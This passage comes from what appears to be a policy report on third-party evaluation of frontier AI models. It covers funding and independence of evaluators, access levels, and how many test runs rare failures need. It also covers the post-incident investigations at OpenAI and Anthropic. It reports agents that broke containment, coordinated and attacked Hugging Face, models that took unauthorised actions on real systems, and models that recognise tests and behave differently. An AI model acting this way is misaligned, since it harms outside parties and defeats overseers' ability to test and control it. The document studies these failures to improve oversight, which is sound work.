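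Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. With two or three qualified teams in biology, it would change little, and a team might know that it would face the same developer again within months. It would probably also improve honesty less than it did in Gujarat, where auditors often invented readings for a low fee, because nobody has shown that the main AI evaluators falsify anything. The improvement in safety would be uncertain too, since Gujarat's regulator could penalise plants, while most AI developers face no comparable authority over test results.

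### Remedies and what they cost

Developers could pay for evaluations through a pooled fund instead of paying evaluators directly. Suppose ten evaluations a year cost $3 million each. A public body or an independent foundation would collect the $30 million from developers in proportion to their revenue, so a company with 40% of the combined revenue would pay $12 million. The fund would set the fees and pay the evaluators. A harsh report wouldn't change what the company owes, and the evaluator wouldn't lose income by writing one.

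But whoever runs the fund gains power over the whole field, and developers will try to influence its board instead of individual evaluators. A voluntary fund is also weak because an angry developer can stop contributing, and making contributions compulsory requires a law. Taxpayers could pay instead, but the evaluators would then depend on politicians, some of whom want their country's AI companies to win.

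A third party could choose the evaluator for each job by keeping a list of qualified teams, removing any with a conflict of interest, and picking one of the rest at random. The developer could object for a stated reason, such as a security failure, but not because it expected a critical report. The drawback is that the team that knows the model best might not be picked, and each new team needs time to learn the developer's systems. While there are so few evaluators, it might be better to let the developer choose one team and have the third party choose a second to recheck part of the work.

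Under a cooling-off period, an evaluator would have to wait, perhaps a year, before working for a company they had assessed, and a former employee would have to wait before assessing an old employer. To cover Bak-Coleman's case, evaluators would also have to report any job offer at once and step aside if they wanted to consider it. These rules would shrink the pool of evaluators, because few good engineers will accept a low salary and a year's ban from the best-paying employers unless someone pays them during the wait.

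A researcher who tests a public model without permission risks losing access or receiving a legal threat, so some researchers have called for a safe harbour, a promise that companies won't punish good-faith testing. Adan and colleagues say their framework doesn't measure such protections. An evaluator with a contract mainly needs protection from being sued for publishing an accurate finding. Both kinds of protection make it harder for a company to act against someone who is careless or steals secrets, so they should depend on following agreed rules for testing and disclosure.

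Employees who talk to evaluators also need protection. California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the most serious safety risks when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so the law may not protect someone in Korbak's position. Lawmakers could add evaluators the company has formally appointed. Companies would reasonably worry that staff might use this protection to pass on secrets unrelated to safety.

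An arbitrator could settle disputes over access. Suppose an evaluator asks for a set of training records, and the developer refuses, saying they reveal a valuable technique. An arbitrator whom both sides accepted in advance would look at the records and decide within a few days whether to release them, release part of them, or let the evaluator read them on the premises. It would be hard to find someone with the necessary knowledge and no ties to either side, and the arbitrator would be one more person who could leak the records. A slow arbitrator would be useless before a launch, because the developer could win by waiting.

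A right to publish would be the easiest of these remedies to start with, since it needs only a better contract. The evaluator could publish its main conclusions without the developer's approval. The developer could remove kinds of information listed in the contract, such as details that help build weapons or reveal trade secrets, but the evaluator could always say that something was missing and how much it mattered. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already has much of this. Developers may respond by showing evaluators less. That would be a real loss, because METR's most informative evidence at Anthropic was also what the company least wanted to publish. A second independent team could read that kind of evidence in full and report whether it agreed with the evaluator.

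### Evidence of independence in fact

An evaluator can follow every rule on funding and employment and still be timid, so its record is better evidence of independence than its policies. METR's record with Anthropic is fairly good. In May 2026 it published the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, with an appendix on the differences (METR 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise its own text as well. In November METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic has continued to invite METR back.

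None of these findings seems to have stopped Anthropic from launching a model, though, and METR agreed with the company that the overall risk was low. Criticism is easier for a company to tolerate when it doesn't challenge the main conclusion. An evaluator would have much better proof of its independence if it said a flagship model wasn't safe to release, published its reasons and still got the same access to the next model.

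Rechecking an evaluator's work would supply evidence sooner. A second team, paid by someone else, could repeat a random sample of the evaluator's tests and read the unredacted evidence behind some of its judgements. If the evaluator's errors consistently favoured the companies that paid it or gave it access, that pattern would indicate a problem even if each error looked innocent. The recheck should also cover reports on companies the evaluator has no relationship with, to distinguish favouritism from a generally lenient method.

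Evaluators could also keep a public register of every engagement they begin, listing the dates, the funder, any redactions and the reason it ended. Readers could then see which engagements ended without a published report. If companies mostly withdrew after seeing a draft, the published reports would be a biased sample, however honest the evaluators were.

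## Whether access and time allow useful findings

Even a skilled, independent evaluator can only test the version of the model that the developer provides, for as long as the developer provides it. In 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A good team can find an obvious danger in a week, but it needs much longer to show that a danger is absent, which is the result a developer hopes for just before a launch.

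### What the Code asks developers to provide

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice lists what a team needs to evaluate a model, and Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to provide it to external evaluators too:

1. Adequate access to the model, which may include its written reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards.
2. Information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and past test results.
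3. Enough time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results.
4. Enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, with staff and engineers to match.

The Code gives "at least 20 business days" only as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A developer that allows ten days can therefore still argue that ten were enough, and might be right if the evaluator had already built the test. The standard for access is even looser, because the Code requires most of the items only "as appropriate".

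A developer that advertises for evaluators for 20 business days and then gives them 20 to work has to start eight weeks before launch. Leading labs release models so often that they might have to start looking for the next evaluator almost as soon as the last model launches. Charnock and colleagues add that a model can change a lot during the 20 days of testing, so that the results apply to a version nobody will use. Evaluators could reduce this problem by doing most of the work on an early version and repeating the decisive tests on the final one.

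The Code also forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise a developer could learn the questions and train its next model to pass the tests.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues object that the Code doesn't explain what appropriate access means in practice. They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one below. The last row of the table is based on their account of what evaluators can detect at each level.

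| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning; training checkpoints; a helpful-only version; safety filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data; sampling settings; the probability of each word the model might write | Full view of the model's internal workings; custom training objectives; direct access to the safety filters |
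| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, design of the safeguards, brief statements about internal results | Detailed methods behind the internal tests; settings for the model's tools | Full internal reports and transcripts, contents of the datasets, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |
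| What a clean result makes unlikely | Dangers that known prompting tricks would bring out | Dangers that retraining or a stronger attack would bring out | Some abilities or behaviours that the model hides |

At AL1, evaluators can use a helpful-only model, so refusals needn't hide what the model can do. But evaluators can't try every prompt, so the result depends heavily on which ones they think of. If the answers to questions about pathogens are bad, evaluators may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the information or needs a better prompt.

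With AL2, the team can train the model on examples of good answers and see whether its score rises sharply. The team can also read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word or part of a word. If a model would begin a dangerous answer one time in 1,000, the team can estimate that rate from the log-probabilities instead of asking the question thousands of times. Log-probabilities are less useful for agents, whose behaviour may depend on hundreds of earlier steps.

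AL3 adds access to activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Evaluators can train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise the pattern that appears when a model deliberately underperforms, and then look for that pattern during a test. This gives them a better chance of finding a hidden ability, though a probe may miss kinds of hiding it wasn't trained on.

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for too little of another. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. A team with only black-box access could read a complete description of the training data and still never type the phrase.

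Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 is the minimum the Code allows, though they admit that the Code leaves room for disagreement. They also believe that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers today. Their evidence for AL3 comes from models whose weights anyone can download. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire, which covers models' internal workings, may soon provide evidence from closed models.

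### What evaluators got in 2025 and 2026

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually had days rather than weeks to test a model, and that no company appeared to have given them more than 20 business days. However, xAI had reported a longer period for Grok-4. The table compares some of the reported arrangements.

| Engagement | What the evaluators had | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and AISI on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | The model before release | Less than a week |
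| xAI's unnamed evaluators on Grok-4, 2025 | A helpful-only model | More than five weeks |
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | The most capable internal models and private information | 16 February to 16 March |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of one report | Not stated |
| AISI's Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | The model before release, with cyber safeguards off | Four days |

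In 2026 METR got much better information than outsiders usually had in 2025, but test periods didn't reliably get longer. METR had about 20 business days to cover all four companies, an average of about five days each.

Four days was less of a handicap for AISI than for most teams, because it had already built Zero Energy and could start the runs as soon as it had the model. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take more than a week one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. A small team that had to write a new test, and had computing power for only one run at a time, would have learned very little in four days.

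### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, for example by deleting a log to hide a mistake. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the failure rate and n is the number of runs. The model behaves well in one run with probability 0.999, and in 300 runs in a row with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74. So 300 runs have only about a 26% chance of revealing the problem. To find how many runs give a chosen chance c of seeing it, rearrange the formula:

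n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance, the answer is about 2,995 runs.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 runs show it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

Even at a failure rate of one in 10,000, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

An evaluator who sees no failures in n runs can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the model could still be misbehaving in nearly 1% of cases. In its tests of hacking puzzles, AISI averages five runs for recent models. That is reasonable for estimating an average over many puzzles, but a model that fails a single puzzle all five times could still have a success rate of up to 45% on it.

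A positive result needs far fewer runs than a negative one. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 on Zero Energy put its true success rate above about 78%, with the same confidence. If it had failed all 12 runs, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%. At $168 a run, an attacker with that success rate would spend less than $800 on average to get in.

AISI would have to spend roughly $500,000 on model usage to have a 95% chance of catching a one-in-1,000 failure on Zero Energy, and would need about 480 copies of the network running at once to finish in four days. Evaluators can easily repeat short, cheap tests often enough to catch failures this rare, but not the long tasks on which agents are most likely to cause serious harm.

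Real runs are often not independent. If a model misbehaves only when somebody threatens to replace it, 3,000 repeats of a task without that threat will not reveal the misbehavior. Varying the situations is usually better than repeating one, although the formula then applies only to the average failure rate across the situations tested. Someone also has to notice the failure. If a monitor detects four out of five failures, the required number of runs rises from 2,995 to 3,744.

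Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a July search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company reported three cases in which models had broken into real systems, or very roughly one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a 300-run test would have less than a 1% chance of including one.

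The search also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, before METR had read any of it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. No outside team could match that scan by running its own tests, which is a good reason to give evaluators access to company records.

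### When a test draws out too little

The detection formula assumes that the test gives the model a fair chance to show what it can do. Suppose a model can break into a certain network 40% of the time with good tools, but only 2% of the time with tools a hurried evaluator put together. In 12 runs, the hurried team has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. With good tools, the chance of missing the ability would be about 0.2%. Better elicitation can therefore improve detection more than hundreds of extra runs would.

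Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires evaluators to match both the skill of likely attackers and the tools the model will have in normal use. A team with a week can rarely do either, because it has to rely on existing prompts and benchmarks. Charnock and colleagues say that teams with three weeks or less usually can't build new tools for the model or rerun failed tests. If a software bug makes the model look weak on the fourth day of a five-day test, there may be no time to fix it.

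Developers can save evaluators days of trial and error by telling them which prompts and tools worked best in internal tests. In one 2025 evaluation, OpenAI only assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is useful if the evaluator worries about having missed something large, but it doesn't help the team get better performance from the model. Full internal reports would help with that, if the evaluators had time to read them.

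### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator can elicit a model's abilities well and still get a misleading result if the model recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 90% of the evaluator's runs. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1%, so the evaluator needs 2,995 runs instead of 299 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model recognises every test, extra runs will not reveal the problem.

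This worry affected how Apollo Research could interpret its results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in the tests, but Apollo couldn't be sure whether it was honest or had noticed it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among the limits of its own assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and adds that they might have stronger covert capabilities.

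A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse than usual. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to real systems. A model might reasonably take risks in a simulation that it would avoid elsewhere, so a bad result in an obviously artificial test may overstate the danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still treats the incidents as partly an alignment problem, because the models engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

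Evaluators can make a test more realistic, for instance by copying tasks from real work, but a capable model may still detect the test from small differences. Reading the model's written reasoning helps if that reasoning mentions a possible test. With white-box access, evaluators can also look for internal signs that the model has detected the test, and try to suppress them to see whether its behaviour changes. Records of ordinary use avoid the problem more directly, and embedded evaluators are the outsiders most likely to see them.

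### What outsiders found, and what changed

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke into a test network called Zero Energy in every run they finished. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In April, the best result on AISI's networks had been Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended one. According to Constantin, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier networks.

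AISI's result is strong evidence of ability with safeguards off, but Zero Energy had no defenders. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. AISI's result might therefore have been less dramatic if a security team had been watching the network.

There is no public evidence that the Zero Energy result changed GPT-6.2 Astra's release. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber at launch, and AISI's later publication supported that rating. OpenAI may have used AISI's private results when choosing the rating or the safeguards, but the published accounts don't establish this.

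In METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance may not hold for the next model, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. One unredacted document, with examples missing from the public version, was enough to make them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

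METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued in February that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used extra non-public material and judged that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Nothing published shows that either review changed a safeguard or delayed a model.

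GPT-5.5 is still the clearest case of an outside finding changing a safeguard. OpenAI updated the model's cyber safeguards after AISI broke them. With a few more days, AISI might have been able to verify the repair. The finding may also have helped later models, because OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI doesn't separate jailbreaks found by outsiders from those found by its own staff, so readers can't tell how much the outsiders contributed.

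In August, Anthropic changed its security and alignment practices after four incidents. AISI had reported one of them, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic had found the other three itself, so AISI deserves only part of the credit for the changes.

### Keeping deeper access secure

Developers have good reasons to be careful with access. A helpful-only model could assist a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack, and log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, grouped such dangers into seven kinds:

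- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that continues after the work ends

A report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares the dangers of six types of access, from simple queries to the model's internals and the computers it runs on. Google supported the work, which drew on consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier labs. Comparing types of access is more useful than arguing about whether access in general is safe. For example, a team that needs log-probabilities for a week doesn't need the weights, and its account can expire afterwards.

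Most of the protections are familiar from other industries. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run certain white-box tests through an API, so the weights never leave those servers. It can also log evaluators' activity and limit what they can see. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer, could eventually let evaluators test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but they don't yet handle large computations well.

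One of these protections, detailed logging, conflicts with the Code's rule on test data. Logs help a developer notice that someone has stolen an evaluator's password, but they may also record the evaluator's questions. The developer and evaluator could agree to log connection times, volumes and file transfers without keeping the text. For dangerous biology tests, an evaluator might allow a separate security team to read the text after an alarm, as long as the people who train the model can't see it.

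The evaluator incidents disclosed in 2026 were more ordinary than the theft of a model's weights. The API key that attackers stole from METR gave access only to public models. All four of Anthropic's misconfiguration incidents happened in environments built by the same evaluation partner. Limiting that partner to black-box access wouldn't have prevented them, because the problem was that the environments were connected to the internet. Developers should check how evaluators contain the models before debating whether to give evaluators access to log-probabilities.

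Charnock and colleagues conclude that the risks remaining after such protections don't justify withholding AL2. That seems right for an established team working through the developer's own systems. The case for white-box access (AL3) is less clear, because it carries the greatest risks and outsiders haven't yet shown how much more they would find with it in a closed model.

### A comparison that would settle it

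METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report offer the closest comparison of shallow and deep access. One was based on a single document and the other on extensive private data. METR concluded only in the second that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. However, the reviews covered different risks, so the extra finding may be due to the subject rather than the access. METR also says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

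A better comparison would give several teams the same model and the same question. The organisers would plant problems in some copies of the model, such as a hidden skill, a secret trigger and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. They would leave other copies unchanged to check for false alarms. Every team would start with a week of black-box access and write down its conclusions. For the next three weeks, half the teams chosen at random would keep the same access while the other half moved up to AL2 or AL3. All teams would then write a second report.

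If the teams with deeper access found many more of the planted problems than the teams given only more time, developers should accept the extra security work for important releases. If both groups improved equally, the 20 business days would matter more than the log-probabilities. If neither improved much, a week of black-box testing would be more worthwhile than its critics think, at least for problems like the planted ones. A developer could run the experiment on a model it has already retired, so that a leak would do less damage and no launch would be delayed.

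## What happened when outsiders were called in after an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work alone in a closed environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The attack ended on 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

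OpenAI asked METR to examine how the agents had behaved. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and brought in Ryan Greenblatt, whom Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) identifies as Redwood Research's chief scientist. They agreed the terms with OpenAI only after the attack, so the case is a fair test of what outsiders can do in an emergency without emergency terms arranged in advance.

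### Six days on site

The investigators started work at OpenAI's offices on the evening of 29 July, the day the two sides reached an agreement. That was 16 days after the attack ended and nine days after OpenAI discovered its own role. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | What the investigators could conclude |
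|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; part of the agents' messages, then the full set late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | Explanations of how it had chosen the transcripts, and more time to analyse them | The transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had | They now had about 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of the relevant activity |

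The return visits made a big difference. During the visit of 5–6 August, the investigators took a random sample of messages and found 15 about the Hugging Face attack, but could trace only three of them to an agent in the transcripts they had so far. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the messages. With the final set of transcripts, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages, and probably the right agent for six more. They also discovered that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name.

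If the work had ended after two days, as planned, the public report would have been based on a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence. In the finished report, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, whereas news coverage had said they wanted to steal the answers. The researchers also found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

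### The terms

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using similar unauthorised channels since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the agreement excluded both.

Within those dates, the investigators could answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
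4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions, and the other six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed in public. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published and didn't check its claims.

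The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems, though they could ask for more data. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy. But it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on Sol.

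OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators said OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from gaps the report points out.

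The investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest of their own. METR depends on good relationships with developers, and they worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, though readers can't tell which judgement calls were affected.

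### What an earlier agreement could have saved

An agreement with outsiders wouldn't have sped up the response in the first seven days after the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. The company's monitoring had failed, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The nine days after that are harder to explain. Confidentiality terms, background checks and a standard list of questions don't depend on the details of an incident, so OpenAI and METR could have settled them in the spring, when METR was already studying the company's models. The investigators began work on the evening of the agreement, which suggests that waiting for it was one of the things that delayed them, and that an earlier agreement would have brought them in sooner. This is an inference, because the published accounts don't cover how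 OpenAI spent the nine days, and it must have needed some of them to secure its systems.

Once inside, the investigators lost time to ordinary obstacles. Sol's cyber safeguards interfered with the analysis until OpenAI provided access without them. OpenAI also limited how much text the investigators could process, at first to 40 million tokens a minute, then to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. The two sides could probably have arranged both the access and the higher limits in advance.

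The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to develop their own way to estimate them. An agreement signed in the spring would have helped with this only if it had also changed how OpenAI kept its records.

The transcripts were slow to arrive for several reasons. On 3 August the investigators asked for much broader data, but offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying that a complete collection would take substantially longer. Twelve days later it supplied a set that was narrower than the request but nearly complete for the agreed dates. OpenAI was still working out what had happened, so it probably couldn't have provided this set on the first evening. But it could perhaps have started the search in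 July if the two sides had already agreed on a simple rule for which transcripts to collect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly argues that evaluators can respond faster to an incident if they already have access terms and know the company's systems.

OpenAI's reviews of the drafts also took time. Based on the dates in the report's appendix, OpenAI had a draft for about nine of the 28 days between the first visit and publication. Some of that time was useful, because between 7 and 12 August OpenAI also checked the investigators' analysis and gathered more transcripts. An agreed deadline for comments might have saved a few days.

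### Limits from the incident's size and OpenAI's choices

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and then checked samples of the results.

Relying on AI agents for analysis was a serious weakness. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had been.

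Wijk and colleagues attribute their reliance on AI to the amount of data and the short time they had. No agreement could have made the transcripts short enough for three people to read, but a larger team or a longer stay would have allowed more checking. The investigators had no time to read much of what several of their searches found. A model from another company could also have repeated part of the analysis, which would have reduced the worry about Sol evaluating a similar model. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have allowed that.

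OpenAI's choices explain most of the remaining gaps. The company set the dates, limited quotations and restricted access to the main model. The investigators' report documents these choices, but OpenAI's motives are partly a matter of inference. OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. That date makes sense for a study of the attack, but it also kept the outsiders from examining what the agents did next inside OpenAI. The company cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting quotations.

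Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution. OpenAI might still have been able to keep a copy on isolated machines for supervised experiments, although the published accounts don't establish whether this would have been safe. An earlier agreement could have required such a copy, or a wider scope for the outside review, but only if OpenAI had been willing to sign it. Preparation saves time when both sides already want the same thing, but it helps much less when the developer would rather not be examined.

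### Precedent or public relations?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of AI misbehaviour, a phrase Greenblatt (2026) repeated a day later in a summary with the same title. They were grateful that OpenAI had let them in while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and made time for their questions during an unusually busy period. OpenAI also provided more data after complaints that some was missing, which a company interested only in good publicity could have avoided doing.

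Some critics say the investigation wasn't independent at all. OpenAI decided what the investigators could see, gave them the free model use their analysis depended on, and could remove non-public information from the report. It can also decline to invite them next time. These critics think OpenAI got credit for facing an independent inquiry without giving up control. One of them wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and wanted this required by law if companies won't agree to it.

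Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, objects to the usual excuse for limiting access, which is protecting intellectual property. She points out that nuclear and aircraft companies also have intellectual property to protect, yet outsiders still get access to their systems. The comparison is a good one, though inspectors in those industries usually have legal authority, and METR had only an invitation.

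The critics are right about OpenAI's power, but the report is better than they suggest. It contains embarrassing findings, describes its own weaknesses at length, and includes most of the facts readers need to criticise it. Readers can reasonably treat it as outside evidence about how the agents behaved, but not as an outside judgement of OpenAI, because the agreement excluded the questions on which the company had most to lose, such as why its safeguards failed and whether its repairs would work.

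### METR's call for root-cause investigations

In a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. If so, finding out why it happened would be especially important, but that question was also outside the investigation's scope.

METR had published a proposal for handling such incidents on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that METR wants AI companies to keep track of incidents in which agents misbehave and to have independent researchers lead in-depth investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them closely. METR's report on four companies that spring had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

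In a root-cause investigation, researchers look for what caused the behaviour in the model's training and use. They might find, for example, that one set of training tasks had rewarded cheating. They would then check whether the company's planned fix removes that cause or only prevents a repeat of the same incident. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. The table compares it with METR's proposal and with the terms Anthropic announced in September for an inquiry into its own incidents.

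| | METR's proposal | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, from September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Models | Run every model involved | No access to the main model | Not specified |
| Transcripts | Complete, or the means to recreate the incident | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
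| Staff | Interviews | In-depth talks with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training | Search the training data and, ideally, retrain without parts of it | Out of scope | Not specified |

### The inquiry at Anthropic

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems in three incidents during cyber tests. It had first reviewed the incidents with the evaluation firm Irregular, which was also investigating separately. On 31 August Anthropic was still planning a review by METR, and on 9 September it announced that the two had signed an agreement. By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, which the agreement also covers.

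Anthropic took about six weeks from its first disclosure to announce terms, while OpenAI had outsiders on site nine days after it learned what had happened. But Anthropic's terms are much broader, which may have taken longer to negotiate, and it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Anthropic's case was probably also less urgent, since the fourth incident dated from January.

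Anthropic's own investigation illustrates why a quick first account of an incident should be revisited. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. It now thought Claude had been biased towards seeing a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

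It changed its mind partly because of experiments that METR couldn't do with OpenAI's main model. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made the real internet easier to recognise, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This difference would have been very hard to find from the original transcripts alone.

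Running the models left some questions unanswered. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but it did find that additional alignment training reduced the problem. METR could test whether that explanation holds up and whether Anthropic overlooked a less comfortable one.

METR doesn't appear to have published any findings from the inquiry by early December 2026. Its autumn reports on Anthropic, including the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, dealt with other matters. Eight weeks from the September announcement ended on 4 November, so METR may have extended the inquiry or still be writing it up.

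## How to arrange and practise emergency help in advance

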